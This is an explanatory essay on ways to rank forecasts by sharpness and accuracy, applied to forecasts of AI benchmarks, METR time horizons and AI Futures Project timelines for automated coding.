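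Split is more refined than Steady because someone who hears only Split's forecasts can imitate Steady by always saying 50%. Nobody can imitate Split from Steady's forecasts, which are the same for every question. In general, a calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as a calibrated forecaster B if some rule for replacing A's stated probabilities, possibly at random, produces calibrated forecasts with the same frequencies as B's.

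This is a special case of an order that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s for comparing experiments. In this order, one experiment is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision maker, whatever the stakes, can do at least as well with the first experiment as with the second. A forecaster counts as an experiment whose result is the stated probability, so Split is at least as useful as Steady to every decision maker.

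Another forecaster, Bold, says 0% for 15% of the questions and 100% for another 15%, is always right about these, and says 50% for the remaining 70%. Bold is also more refined than Steady, but Bold and Split are incomparable. Split is never certain, so nobody can recover Bold's certain forecasts from Split's. Nobody can reproduce Split's forecasts from Bold's either. The best attempt is to replace 0% with 20%, replace 100% with 80%, and toss a coin between 20% and 80% whenever Bold says 50%. The answer is then yes for 35% of the questions given a 20% forecast, instead of 20%.

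Two standard scores rank Bold and Split in opposite orders (lower is better):

| Average score | Steady | Split | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Logarithmic (bits) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

DeGroot and Eriksson showed in 1985 that Lorenz curves can test for refinement. Each forecaster's curve shows what share of all the yes answers falls in the first 10% of questions, the first 20% and so on, with the questions sorted from the lowest stated probability to the highest. A more refined forecaster's curve is never above a less refined forecaster's. Steady's curve is a straight diagonal. The first half of the questions contains 20% of the yes answers for Split and 35% for Bold, but the first 15% contains 6% for Split and none for Bold. Their curves therefore cross, so neither forecaster is more refined than the other.

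The concentration curves in earlier sections add up the probabilities within one forecast, while these Lorenz curves compare a forecaster's stated probabilities across many questions. A more refined forecaster's list of stated probabilities is a mean-preserving spread of a less refined forecaster's, so the list is more spread out in the convex order, even though most of the individual forecasts are sharper.

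Even when two forecasters are both calibrated, the one who is more certain about a given question may know less. Suppose the answer to one question in ten turns out to be yes. A forecaster who knows only this says 10% every time. A better-informed colleague says 50% for the tenth of the questions that show warning signs, and about 5.6% for the rest. The colleague is more refined and has the better Brier score (0.072 against 0.090), but is far less certain on a tenth of the questions.

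### Forecast dominance and Murphy diagrams

Real forecasters are rarely calibrated, so a practical comparison can't assume that they are. Ehm and colleagues define another partial order, in which one forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every rule in a given class of proper scoring rules.

For yes-or-no questions, we can check all proper rules using the elementary rules in the first table. Every proper rule is a weighted average of elementary ones, so a forecaster who does at least as well as another at every threshold θ does at least as well under every proper rule. The threshold also has a practical meaning. Suppose a planner loses 1 if an event happens and they are unprepared, preparing costs θ, and they prepare whenever the stated probability exceeds θ. Preparing wastes θ if the event doesn't happen, while failing to prepare loses 1 − θ more than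 preparing would have if it does.

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. Steady's curve is a tent that rises from zero to 0.25 at θ = 0.5 and falls back to zero. Split's curve follows the same tent up to 0.10 at θ = 0.2, stays flat until θ = 0.8, then follows the tent down. A planner with θ = 0.1 prepares every time with either Steady or Split, and so gains nothing from Split's extra knowledge. Bold's curve is a lower tent that peaks at 0.175. It is below Split's when θ is under 0.29 or over 0.71, and above it in between. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally and favours Split. The logarithmic score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives extreme thresholds more weight and favours Bold.

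With real forecasts, an analyst averages the elementary scores over past questions. The analyst has to check only finitely many thresholds, because the curves are straight between the probabilities the forecasters stated. Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between two forecasters' curves with a 95% confidence band, using forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm as an example.

If two forecasters each make perfect use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, theory guarantees that the better-informed one dominates under all suitable scores. Forecasters who misjudge their evidence have no such guarantee, and different scores often rank them differently. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls such dominance a "rare situation".

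Medians allow a simpler check, which is useful because most surveys about AI publish little else. Every scoring function that suits a median gives a penalty of ½|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)| for a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, where *g* is some function that never decreases. If both forecasts fall on the same side of the outcome, the nearer one scores at least as well under every such function, whether *g* is measured in hours, doublings or anything else. If they fall on opposite sides, which one scores better can depend on *g*.

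### A narrower forecast that did worse

Many forecasters have tried to predict the 50% time horizon of AI systems, a measure published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. This is the length of software task that a system has an even chance of completing, according to METR's fitted curve. Task length is measured in the hours a human expert would need.

In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Traders on a play-money prediction site priced the same quantity in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. With a straight line between the market's thresholds at 14 and 16 hours, both forecasts fit the same four bins:

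| Longest 50% time horizon in 2026 | Cotra | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 hours | 20% | 25% |
| 15 to 24 hours | 30% | 41% |
| 24 to 40 hours | 30% | 20% |
| Over 40 hours | 20% | 14% |

When the bins are sorted from most to least likely, the running totals are 41%, 66% and 86% for the market and 30%, 60% and 80% for Cotra, so the market's forecast majorises Cotra's if each bin counts as one outcome. The middle 60% of the market's forecast is also narrower than Cotra's in hours (21 against 25) and slightly narrower in doublings (1.3 against 1.4).

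Doublings are a reasonable scale here, though not for all tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

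METR published new measurements on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours, the outcome is close to the boundary between the two highest bins. Cotra's wider forecast gave both bins more probability than the market did, so its logarithmic score is better by about half a bit whichever bin is correct. Both medians were below the outcome, and Cotra's was closer to it than the market's, which was about 20 hours, so Cotra's median was better under every scoring function that suits a median.

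Cotra's forecast did better because of where it was centred, and its width had little to do with it. Majorisation ignores where a forecast is centred. Multiplying all of the market's hours by 1.18 would move the market's median to 24 hours without changing the shape of its forecast. The market would then give 29% to the third bin and 21% to the fourth, almost exactly Cotra's figures.

The outcome is itself uncertain. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which overlaps all four bins. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The task set has since grown to include longer tasks.

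### A narrower forecast that did better

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders priced nine answers, most of them single years. At one point they gave 15% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 27% to 2028 and 19% to 2029. After the trading volume roughly doubled, they gave 16% to 2025, 41% to 2026, 26% to 2027 and 9% to 2028.

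If each answer is counted as one outcome, the later prices majorise the earlier ones. The first three running totals are 41%, 67% and 83% for the later prices, compared with 27%, 49% and 68% for the earlier ones. The later totals remain higher to the end, though the last few are higher by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. AI systems therefore passed 80% in 2026. The narrower forecast gave that year a probability of 41%, while the wider one gave it 15%, so the narrower forecast had an advantage of about 1.5 bits. A June 2026 update to the benchmark complicates this comparison, because it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

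We would expect this if the traders had learned something between the two dates and used it well. But this comparison is between a market and its own past, so it doesn't show that people who make narrower forecasts than others know more.

### Sharper forecasts about four AI benchmarks

A tournament that began in 2022 provides a comparison between groups. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later came about:

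| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecasts were sharper than the experts' in all four rows, because they gave "no" a higher probability. They were also less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.82 against the experts' 0.58 (lower is better). No other proper scoring rule would reverse this ranking, because the experts' probabilities were closer to the right answer in every row.

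This isn't a fair test of sharpness, because all four events happened and both groups had thought them unlikely, so the sharper group was bound to score worse. It would have scored better if none of them had happened. The tournament's 38 resolved questions, which also cover subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, don't have this selection problem. Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy on those questions.

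### Who came closest on AI progress

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months of forecasts. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that many of the forecasts come from. The panel asked 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for medians and other quantiles. For the best FrontierMath score by 2030, the median expert said 75% and the median member of the public said 50%. The best score has already reached 94% and can't fall, so the experts' figure is better under every scoring function that suits a median. Todd, who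 joined the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which an AI system should succeed four times in five. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and considers that forecast on track.

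On a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set has only 15 problems. At that size, 33% is five problems and 53% is eight, so both scores are noisy.

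The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and Todd gave 7%. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

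Not everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
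| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high. People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by dividing the actual pace of each measure by the pace they had predicted. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. Overall, they found that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which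 a preliminary update in July 2026 raised to about 75%.

The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because they thought that gave a better indicator. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the first round. The grade also depends on which quantity is measured. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, based on new estimates from METR.

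Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its scenario was close to what happened, but a scenario is a single path without probabilities, so this success can't count for or against sharpness. It also can't show whether the scenario's authors were right to be as confident as they were, which is a question about calibration.

### How few independent outcomes there are

The narrower forecast did better on the date for FrontierMath and worse on METR's time horizon, and it was bound to do worse on the tournament's four AI questions. The long list of benchmarks makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, and there is too little of it to say whether narrower AI forecasts tend to be better.

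The outcomes are closely linked because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. Todd traces much of the error to one open question in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. A forecaster who got that question wrong would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

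A calibrated forecaster expects one outcome in five to land above the 80th percentile. If five outcomes are independent, the chance that all five land above it is about 1 in 3,000. If one cause drives all five, the chance can be as high as 1 in 5. Five outcomes above the 80th percentile are therefore strong evidence of poor calibration if the outcomes are independent, but weak evidence if they share a cause. Todd made five forecasts for the panel. Three outcomes were within the stated range and two were far above it, which is consistent with either good or poor calibration.

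Checking calibration would take many outcomes even if they were independent. If a forecaster gives an 80% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, it takes about 64 outcomes for the gap of ten percentage points to equal two standard errors. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament had outcomes for only 38 of its 172 questions, and the next group will resolve in 2030.

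## Three forecasts of when AI will automate coding

Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project use the same computer model and much the same evidence, but some of their forecasts are far wider than others. On 16 August 2026 they each published a forecast for a milestone called Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A chart in Lifland and colleagues' August post gives three percentiles for each forecaster. The waits in brackets run from the date of the post:

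| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 (0.4 years) | November 2027 (1.2 years) | April 2030 (3.7 years) |
| Halstead | January 2027 (0.4 years) | January 2029 (2.4 years) | January 2050 (23.4 years) |
| Lifland | June 2027 (0.8 years) | January 2030 (3.4 years) | October 2070 (44.2 years) |

The waits, in whole months from mid-August to the middle of the stated month, are 5, 15 and 44 for Kokotajlo; 5, 29 and 281 for Halstead; and 10, 41 and 530 for Lifland. The widths, curves and rankings below are new calculations from the forecasters' published dates.

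All three forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government intervening to slow it. The AI Futures Project settled on this condition in August, after finding that some of its forecasters had already assumed it and others may not have. The shared condition makes the forecasts comparable, but they don't predict when the milestone will actually arrive, because a deliberate slowdown would delay it. If that delay is uncertain and independent of the feasible date, a forecast that includes it is an average of shifted copies of the original. By majorisation in years, this average can't be less uncertain than the original.

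The forecasters chose their own parameters for the model and then adjusted its output. Kokotajlo changed the output only slightly. Kokotajlo had predicted the milestone from coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers), from AI company revenue and from METR's time horizons, and was slightly more confident because the three dates were nearly the same. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability that the milestone would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

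Much of the difference in width therefore comes from how far each forecaster trusts the model. The same person guessed the parameters for all three methods, so agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

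### Gaps between the percentiles

These are the gaps between the published percentiles, first in years and then in doublings of the wait:

| Gap | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th to 50th, years | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| 50th to 90th, years | 2.42 | 21.00 | 40.75 |
| 10th to 90th, years | 3.25 | 23.00 | 43.33 |
| 10th to 50th, doublings | 1.58 | 2.54 | 2.04 |
| 50th to 90th, doublings | 1.55 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
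| 10th to 90th, doublings | 3.14 | 5.81 | 5.73 |

In years, every gap between percentiles widens from Kokotajlo to Halstead to Lifland. In doublings, Kokotajlo's gaps are still the narrowest, but the order of Halstead and Lifland depends on the gap. Halstead's median is 5.8 times as far away as the 10th percentile, compared with 4.1 times for Lifland. Above the median, Lifland's gap is wider, with the 90th percentile 12.9 times as far away as the median, compared with 9.7 times for Halstead. The dispersive order of the logarithms therefore can't rank these two forecasts. Halstead's 80% interval is slightly wider in doublings, although Lifland's is nearly twice as wide in years.

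The published dates are rounded to the month, so each could be off by about half a month. This can't change any ranking of gaps measured in years, because rounding changes each gap by a month at most, and the closest two gaps (Halstead's and Lifland's below the median) differ by seven months.

In doublings, rounding affects the early dates far more than the late ones. Moving the 10th percentile from 4.5 to 5.5 months shortens the gap above it by 0.29 doublings, while moving Lifland's 90th percentile by a month changes almost nothing. Allowing for rounding, Halstead's ratio below the median lies between 5.2 and 6.6 and Lifland's between 3.9 and 4.4, so rounding doesn't explain the reversal. But it could determine which 80% interval is wider in doublings, because Halstead's 90th percentile could be 51 to 63 times as far away as the 10th, and Lifland's 50 to 56 times.

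A scale in doublings also needs a starting date, and here the choice matters. Suppose the clock starts *d* months before the forecasts. The two ratios below the median are equal when

(29 + *d*)/(5 + *d*) = (41 + *d*)/(10 + *d*),

which gives *d* = 85/7, or about 12 months. If the clock starts any earlier than August 2025, Lifland's forecast is wider than Halstead's on both sides of the median, as it is in years. Someone who measures progress from the release of an early coding assistant several years ago would find no reversal at all. Starting at the forecast date is natural if the question is how wrong the forecaster might be about the remaining wait, but nothing in the forecasts requires it.

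### What three percentiles can settle

Measured in years, the gaps between the published percentiles all put the three forecasts in the same order. The dispersive order may therefore rank them, but the unpublished percentiles could still overturn that ranking.

Lifland's median and 90th percentile, for example, are 41 years apart, and three percentiles don't show how the 40% probability in that interval is distributed. Suppose 30% falls within the first two years and the other 10% is spread over the remaining 39. The published dates would stay the same, and the forecast could still have a single peak, but Lifland's 50th and 80th percentiles would be only two years apart. Halstead's are six years apart, since Halstead gives an 80% probability of arrival by January 2035. The dispersive order could then no longer rank Lifland's forecast as wider.

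The dispersive order could rank Kokotajlo's and Halstead's forecasts only by coincidence, or if they shared a source for the earliest part of the forecast, because both put their 10th percentile in January 2027. Suppose that each gives some probability to the first days after the forecast, so that both distributions begin at the same point. Halstead's forecast could be more dispersed only if, for every level *u* below 10%, the gap from the start to its *u*th percentile and the gap from there to its 10th percentile were both at least as wide as Kokotajlo's. If the two 10th percentiles coincide exactly, the two gaps have the same total in both forecasts, so each gap must equal Kokotajlo's and the forecasts must be identical over the whole first tenth. Rounding allows them to differ there, but by no more than a month.

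We can conclude even less about majorisation from three percentiles. They give a lower bound on the concentration curve but no upper bound. For example, the 3.25 years between Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles hold 80% of the probability, so the most probable 3.25 years must hold at least that much. But Halstead could put 40% on one week in 2028 and another 40% on one week in 2040 without changing any of the three published dates, and the curve would then reach 80% within two weeks. Nobody believes that forecast, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the shape of the density. Without one, we can't tell from three percentiles whether one of these forecasts majorises another.

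### Concentration curves in years

The simplest assumption is that the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring dates. Kokotajlo's forecast then has a density of 0.24 per year up to January 2027, 0.48 per year from there to November 2027, and 0.17 per year until April 2030. Sorting the pieces by height gives the concentration curve. Halstead's two extra probabilities, for January 2030 and January 2035, allow a second version of that forecast with five dates:

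| Total length | Kokotajlo | Halstead, three dates | Halstead, five dates | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| 1 year | 44% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 years | 62% | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| 3 years | 79% | 51% | 56% | 45% |
| 10 years | at least 90% | 64% | 81% | 56% |
| 20 years | at least 90% | 83% | 88% | 66% |

Kokotajlo's curve is the highest throughout and Lifland's is the lowest, whichever version of Halstead's forecast one uses. Rounding to the month doesn't change this.

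The curves are reliable only up to 90%, because no forecaster published a date for the last 10% of the probability. Suppose each forecaster spreads that 10% evenly up to some final date, and more thinly than the earlier probability. Kokotajlo's forecast then majorises Halstead's exactly when its final date is no later than Halstead's, and the same rule applies to Halstead's forecast and Lifland's. These conditions seem likely to hold, given how much earlier Kokotajlo's other dates are. But if Kokotajlo gave 5% to "never" and Halstead gave it 1%, and "never" counted as an endless stretch of time, their curves would cross far out in the tail and neither forecast would majorise the other.

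The missing tenth affects variance much more. If Lifland's missing tenth runs to 2100, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 19 years, and if it runs to 2200, about 34 years. Most of that difference comes from the assumed end date rather than the dates Lifland published.

Halstead's extra probabilities also allow a test of the even spread. With only three dates, spreading 40% evenly between January 2029 and January 2050 implies a 52% chance of arrival by January 2030 and a 61% chance by January 2035. Halstead's own figures are 60% and 80%, so the even spread puts far too much probability in the 2040s. Including these figures raises the curve at ten years from 64% to 81%. Lifland's forecast has an even longer stretch above the median, so the table probably understates Lifland's curve by at least as much.

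It is reasonable to rank Halstead's forecast as less uncertain than Lifland's in years, but this depends on Lifland's probability not being bunched in the early 2030s. In the invented version of Lifland's forecast, which puts 30% in the two years after the median, the most probable five years and five months hold 80% of the probability. In Halstead's five-date forecast, they hold only 68%. But Halstead's most probable single year would still hold more than Lifland's, 22% against 15%, so the two forecasts would be incomparable.

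Kokotajlo's forecast is less sensitive to this choice. Its median is 3.0 times as far away as its 10th percentile, and its 90th percentile is 2.9 times as far away as its median, so a log-normal curve with a log-spread of about 0.85 fits the three dates almost exactly. This curve puts 47% of the probability in the most probable year, compared with 44% for the even spread. Both figures are well above those for the other two forecasts. A log-normal curve can't fit those two well, because their upper halves are longer than their lower halves even when measured in doublings.

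### Concentration curves in doublings

An even spread can also mean an equal amount of probability per doubling of the wait. This fits Halstead's extra probabilities better, though still not well: it implies 56% by January 2030 and 72% by January 2035. It also makes the first tenth awkward, since that part of the forecast reaches back through one month, one week, one day and so on, and never arrives at zero. The next table therefore covers only the 80% between the outer percentiles, and assumes that both tails are thinner than the middle:

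| Total length in doublings | Kokotajlo | Halstead, three dates | Halstead, five dates | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| 3 | 77% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | at least 80% | 58% | 65% | 61% |
| 5 | at least 80% | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Kokotajlo's forecast is again the least uncertain. But with three dates each, Lifland's curve is above Halstead's at every length, so Lifland's forecast is less uncertain than Halstead's, the reverse of their ranking in years. The dispersive order couldn't rank these two forecasts in doublings because it compares the gaps between matching percentiles, and Halstead's forecast is wider in one half while Lifland's is wider in the other. Majorisation instead starts with the densest part of each forecast, wherever it falls, and Lifland's is denser between the 10th percentile and the median than Halstead's is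 anywhere.

But Lifland's lead is small. Where Lifland's curve reaches 80%, Halstead's is at 79%, and moving the published dates by half a month can make the curves cross there. With Halstead's five dates, the curves cross regardless, because Lifland's is higher at three doublings and Halstead's is higher at four.

That last comparison isn't quite fair to Lifland. Spreading probability evenly between known dates assumes the most uncertainty those dates allow, so each extra date can raise a forecaster's curve but never lower it. Halstead mentioned two more dates than Lifland, and might look less uncertain for that reason alone. Using the same percentiles for everyone removes this bias, but it means ignoring Halstead's two extra dates.

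Entropy gives an idea of how close the two forecasts are in uncertainty. If we take three dates from each forecast and spread the probability evenly between them on the scale in question, Lifland's entropy over the middle 80% is 0.66 bits higher than Halstead's in years but 0.07 bits lower in doublings. Including Halstead's extra dates shrinks the difference in doublings to less than 0.01 bits. The published dates don't support any ranking of the two in doublings, though an analyst who had calculated only entropy might report that Halstead is very slightly more uncertain.

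### How one parameter moves the date by 21 years

Long right tails like Halstead's and Lifland's can come from uncertainty about a single number. The clearest example is in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note on the AI Futures Project's model at the time. One of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is harder or easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing it could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a 21-year difference that matches the gap between Halstead's median and 90th percentile.

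Invented numbers show why this parameter has so much influence. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes five months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more:

| Doublings still needed | 10% less each time | Same each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 months | 50 months | 80 months |
| 20 | 44 months | 100 months | 286 months |

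If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an endless series of them would take only 50 months. If doublings get longer instead, each one adds more time than the last, and the total has no limit. The effect of the parameter therefore depends heavily on how many doublings the milestone requires, which is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon (at an 80% success rate) from three years of human work to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings.

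Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and didn't endorse the model's extreme sensitivity to it. By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to a similar view. They call the disagreement about this trend a huge weakness of their original method, and say it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder. They therefore added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and now give uplift the most weight. Kwa's 21 years apply to an earlier version of the model, so they shouldn't be read as an error bar on the August forecasts.

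Changing a model's structure can affect its forecast as much as changing its parameters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December version that Kwa examined, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in August is only 3.25 years wide. A forecaster who had seen one rewrite move the date that much could reasonably want a wider interval, unless the new methods are much better than the old ones. Kokotajlo thinks they are better, and the other two forecasters left more room for mistakes.

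Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. In slower simulations, most of the delay comes from two parameters: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much more capable AI has to become to take over a larger share of the work. The 2032 date isn't comparable with the three forecasts above because it is for a different milestone and Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions.

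Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Halstead gives a 20% chance that Automated Coder arrives after January 2035, and the August forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If Kwa is right, nearly all of that 20% is the probability of a stall, for example because computing power and research staff grow more slowly while no new methods appear. Some of it reflects errors that all the models share if Halstead is right to distrust them. Uncertainty about shared errors is hard to simulate, which may be why Halstead and Lifland added it by judgement.

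### Choosing between years and doublings

The choice of scale affects where Halstead and Lifland rank, but not where Kokotajlo does, at least up to the 90th percentile. The best scale depends on what the comparison is for.

Measuring uncertainty in years suits a planner who pays for each year of readiness. Suppose an organisation can pay a team to stand ready for three years in total. With the even spread and the best choice of dates, the team's chance of being ready when AI automates coding is 79% under Kokotajlo's forecast, 56% under Halstead's with five dates and 45% under Lifland's.

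Doublings are better for judging how much a forecaster claims to know about the process behind the date. The simplest of the August methods shows why. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

wait = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)),

where *u* is the present uplift and *U* is the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the wait would be 15 months, and at seven months it would be 30. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it produces the same error in doublings for a short wait as for a long one.

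The required uplift matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median estimate, adds less than four months to the wait. The present uplift is a larger source of error. The top of the range METR measured in a study of software developers was 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. If the present uplift were 1.2, the wait would be nearly 33 months.

The table of growing and shrinking doublings shows the same pattern. With ten doublings to go, making each one 10% shorter than the one before brings the date forward by 17 months, and making each one 10% longer delays it by 30 months. As ratios, these changes are similar (1.5 and 1.6). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential trend can change its timing a lot.

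A forecaster who moves all the dates later will usually also widen the interval in years. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should reduce uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. It added that if the milestone looked further away, the forecasters might become less confident, because their uncertainty would spread over more years in the right tail. Part of the reason is that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in the later years of the projection. If all the waits in a forecast grow by the same factor, its width measured in doublings stays the same.

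Forecasters may also think in ratios when they set their percentiles. In Cotra's forecast of AI's time horizon, the median is 9 hours above the 20th percentile and 16 hours below the 80th, but it is 1.6 times the 20th percentile and the 80th is 1.67 times the median. Kokotajlo's dates are just as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Halstead's and Lifland's are less lopsided on that scale than in calendar time, but still uneven.

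Neither scale is needed if a decision depends on a single deadline, such as whether to have a plan in place by the end of 2027. With the even spread in years, the chance that Automated Coder arrives by then is 52% for Kokotajlo, 29% for Halstead and 18% for Lifland. As yes-or-no forecasts, Kokotajlo's is the most uncertain and Lifland's is the least, although Lifland's has by far the widest 80% interval in years. A spread that is even in doublings changes the percentages to 54%, 37% and 24% but doesn't change the order of uncertainty.

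### The November update

All three forecasters had changed their minds by 10 November. The update Lifland and colleagues published that day mainly concerns a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Every author now thinks AI will probably reach the milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot.

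*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do all the programming in a leading AI project. Automated Coder should therefore arrive no later than Superhuman AI Researcher. If the authors put the chance of the researcher arriving by the end of 2027 above 50%, they must put the chance for the coder at least as high. In that case, Halstead's median for Automated Coder is at least a year earlier than it was in August, and Lifland's is at least two years earlier.

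The reason was a METR report on the AI company Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, and one surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. But progress was faster than forecast, and Kokotajlo's forecast already gave fast progress the highest probability of the three. Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts were much wider because of their long tails on the slow side, which did not make a fast outcome more probable.

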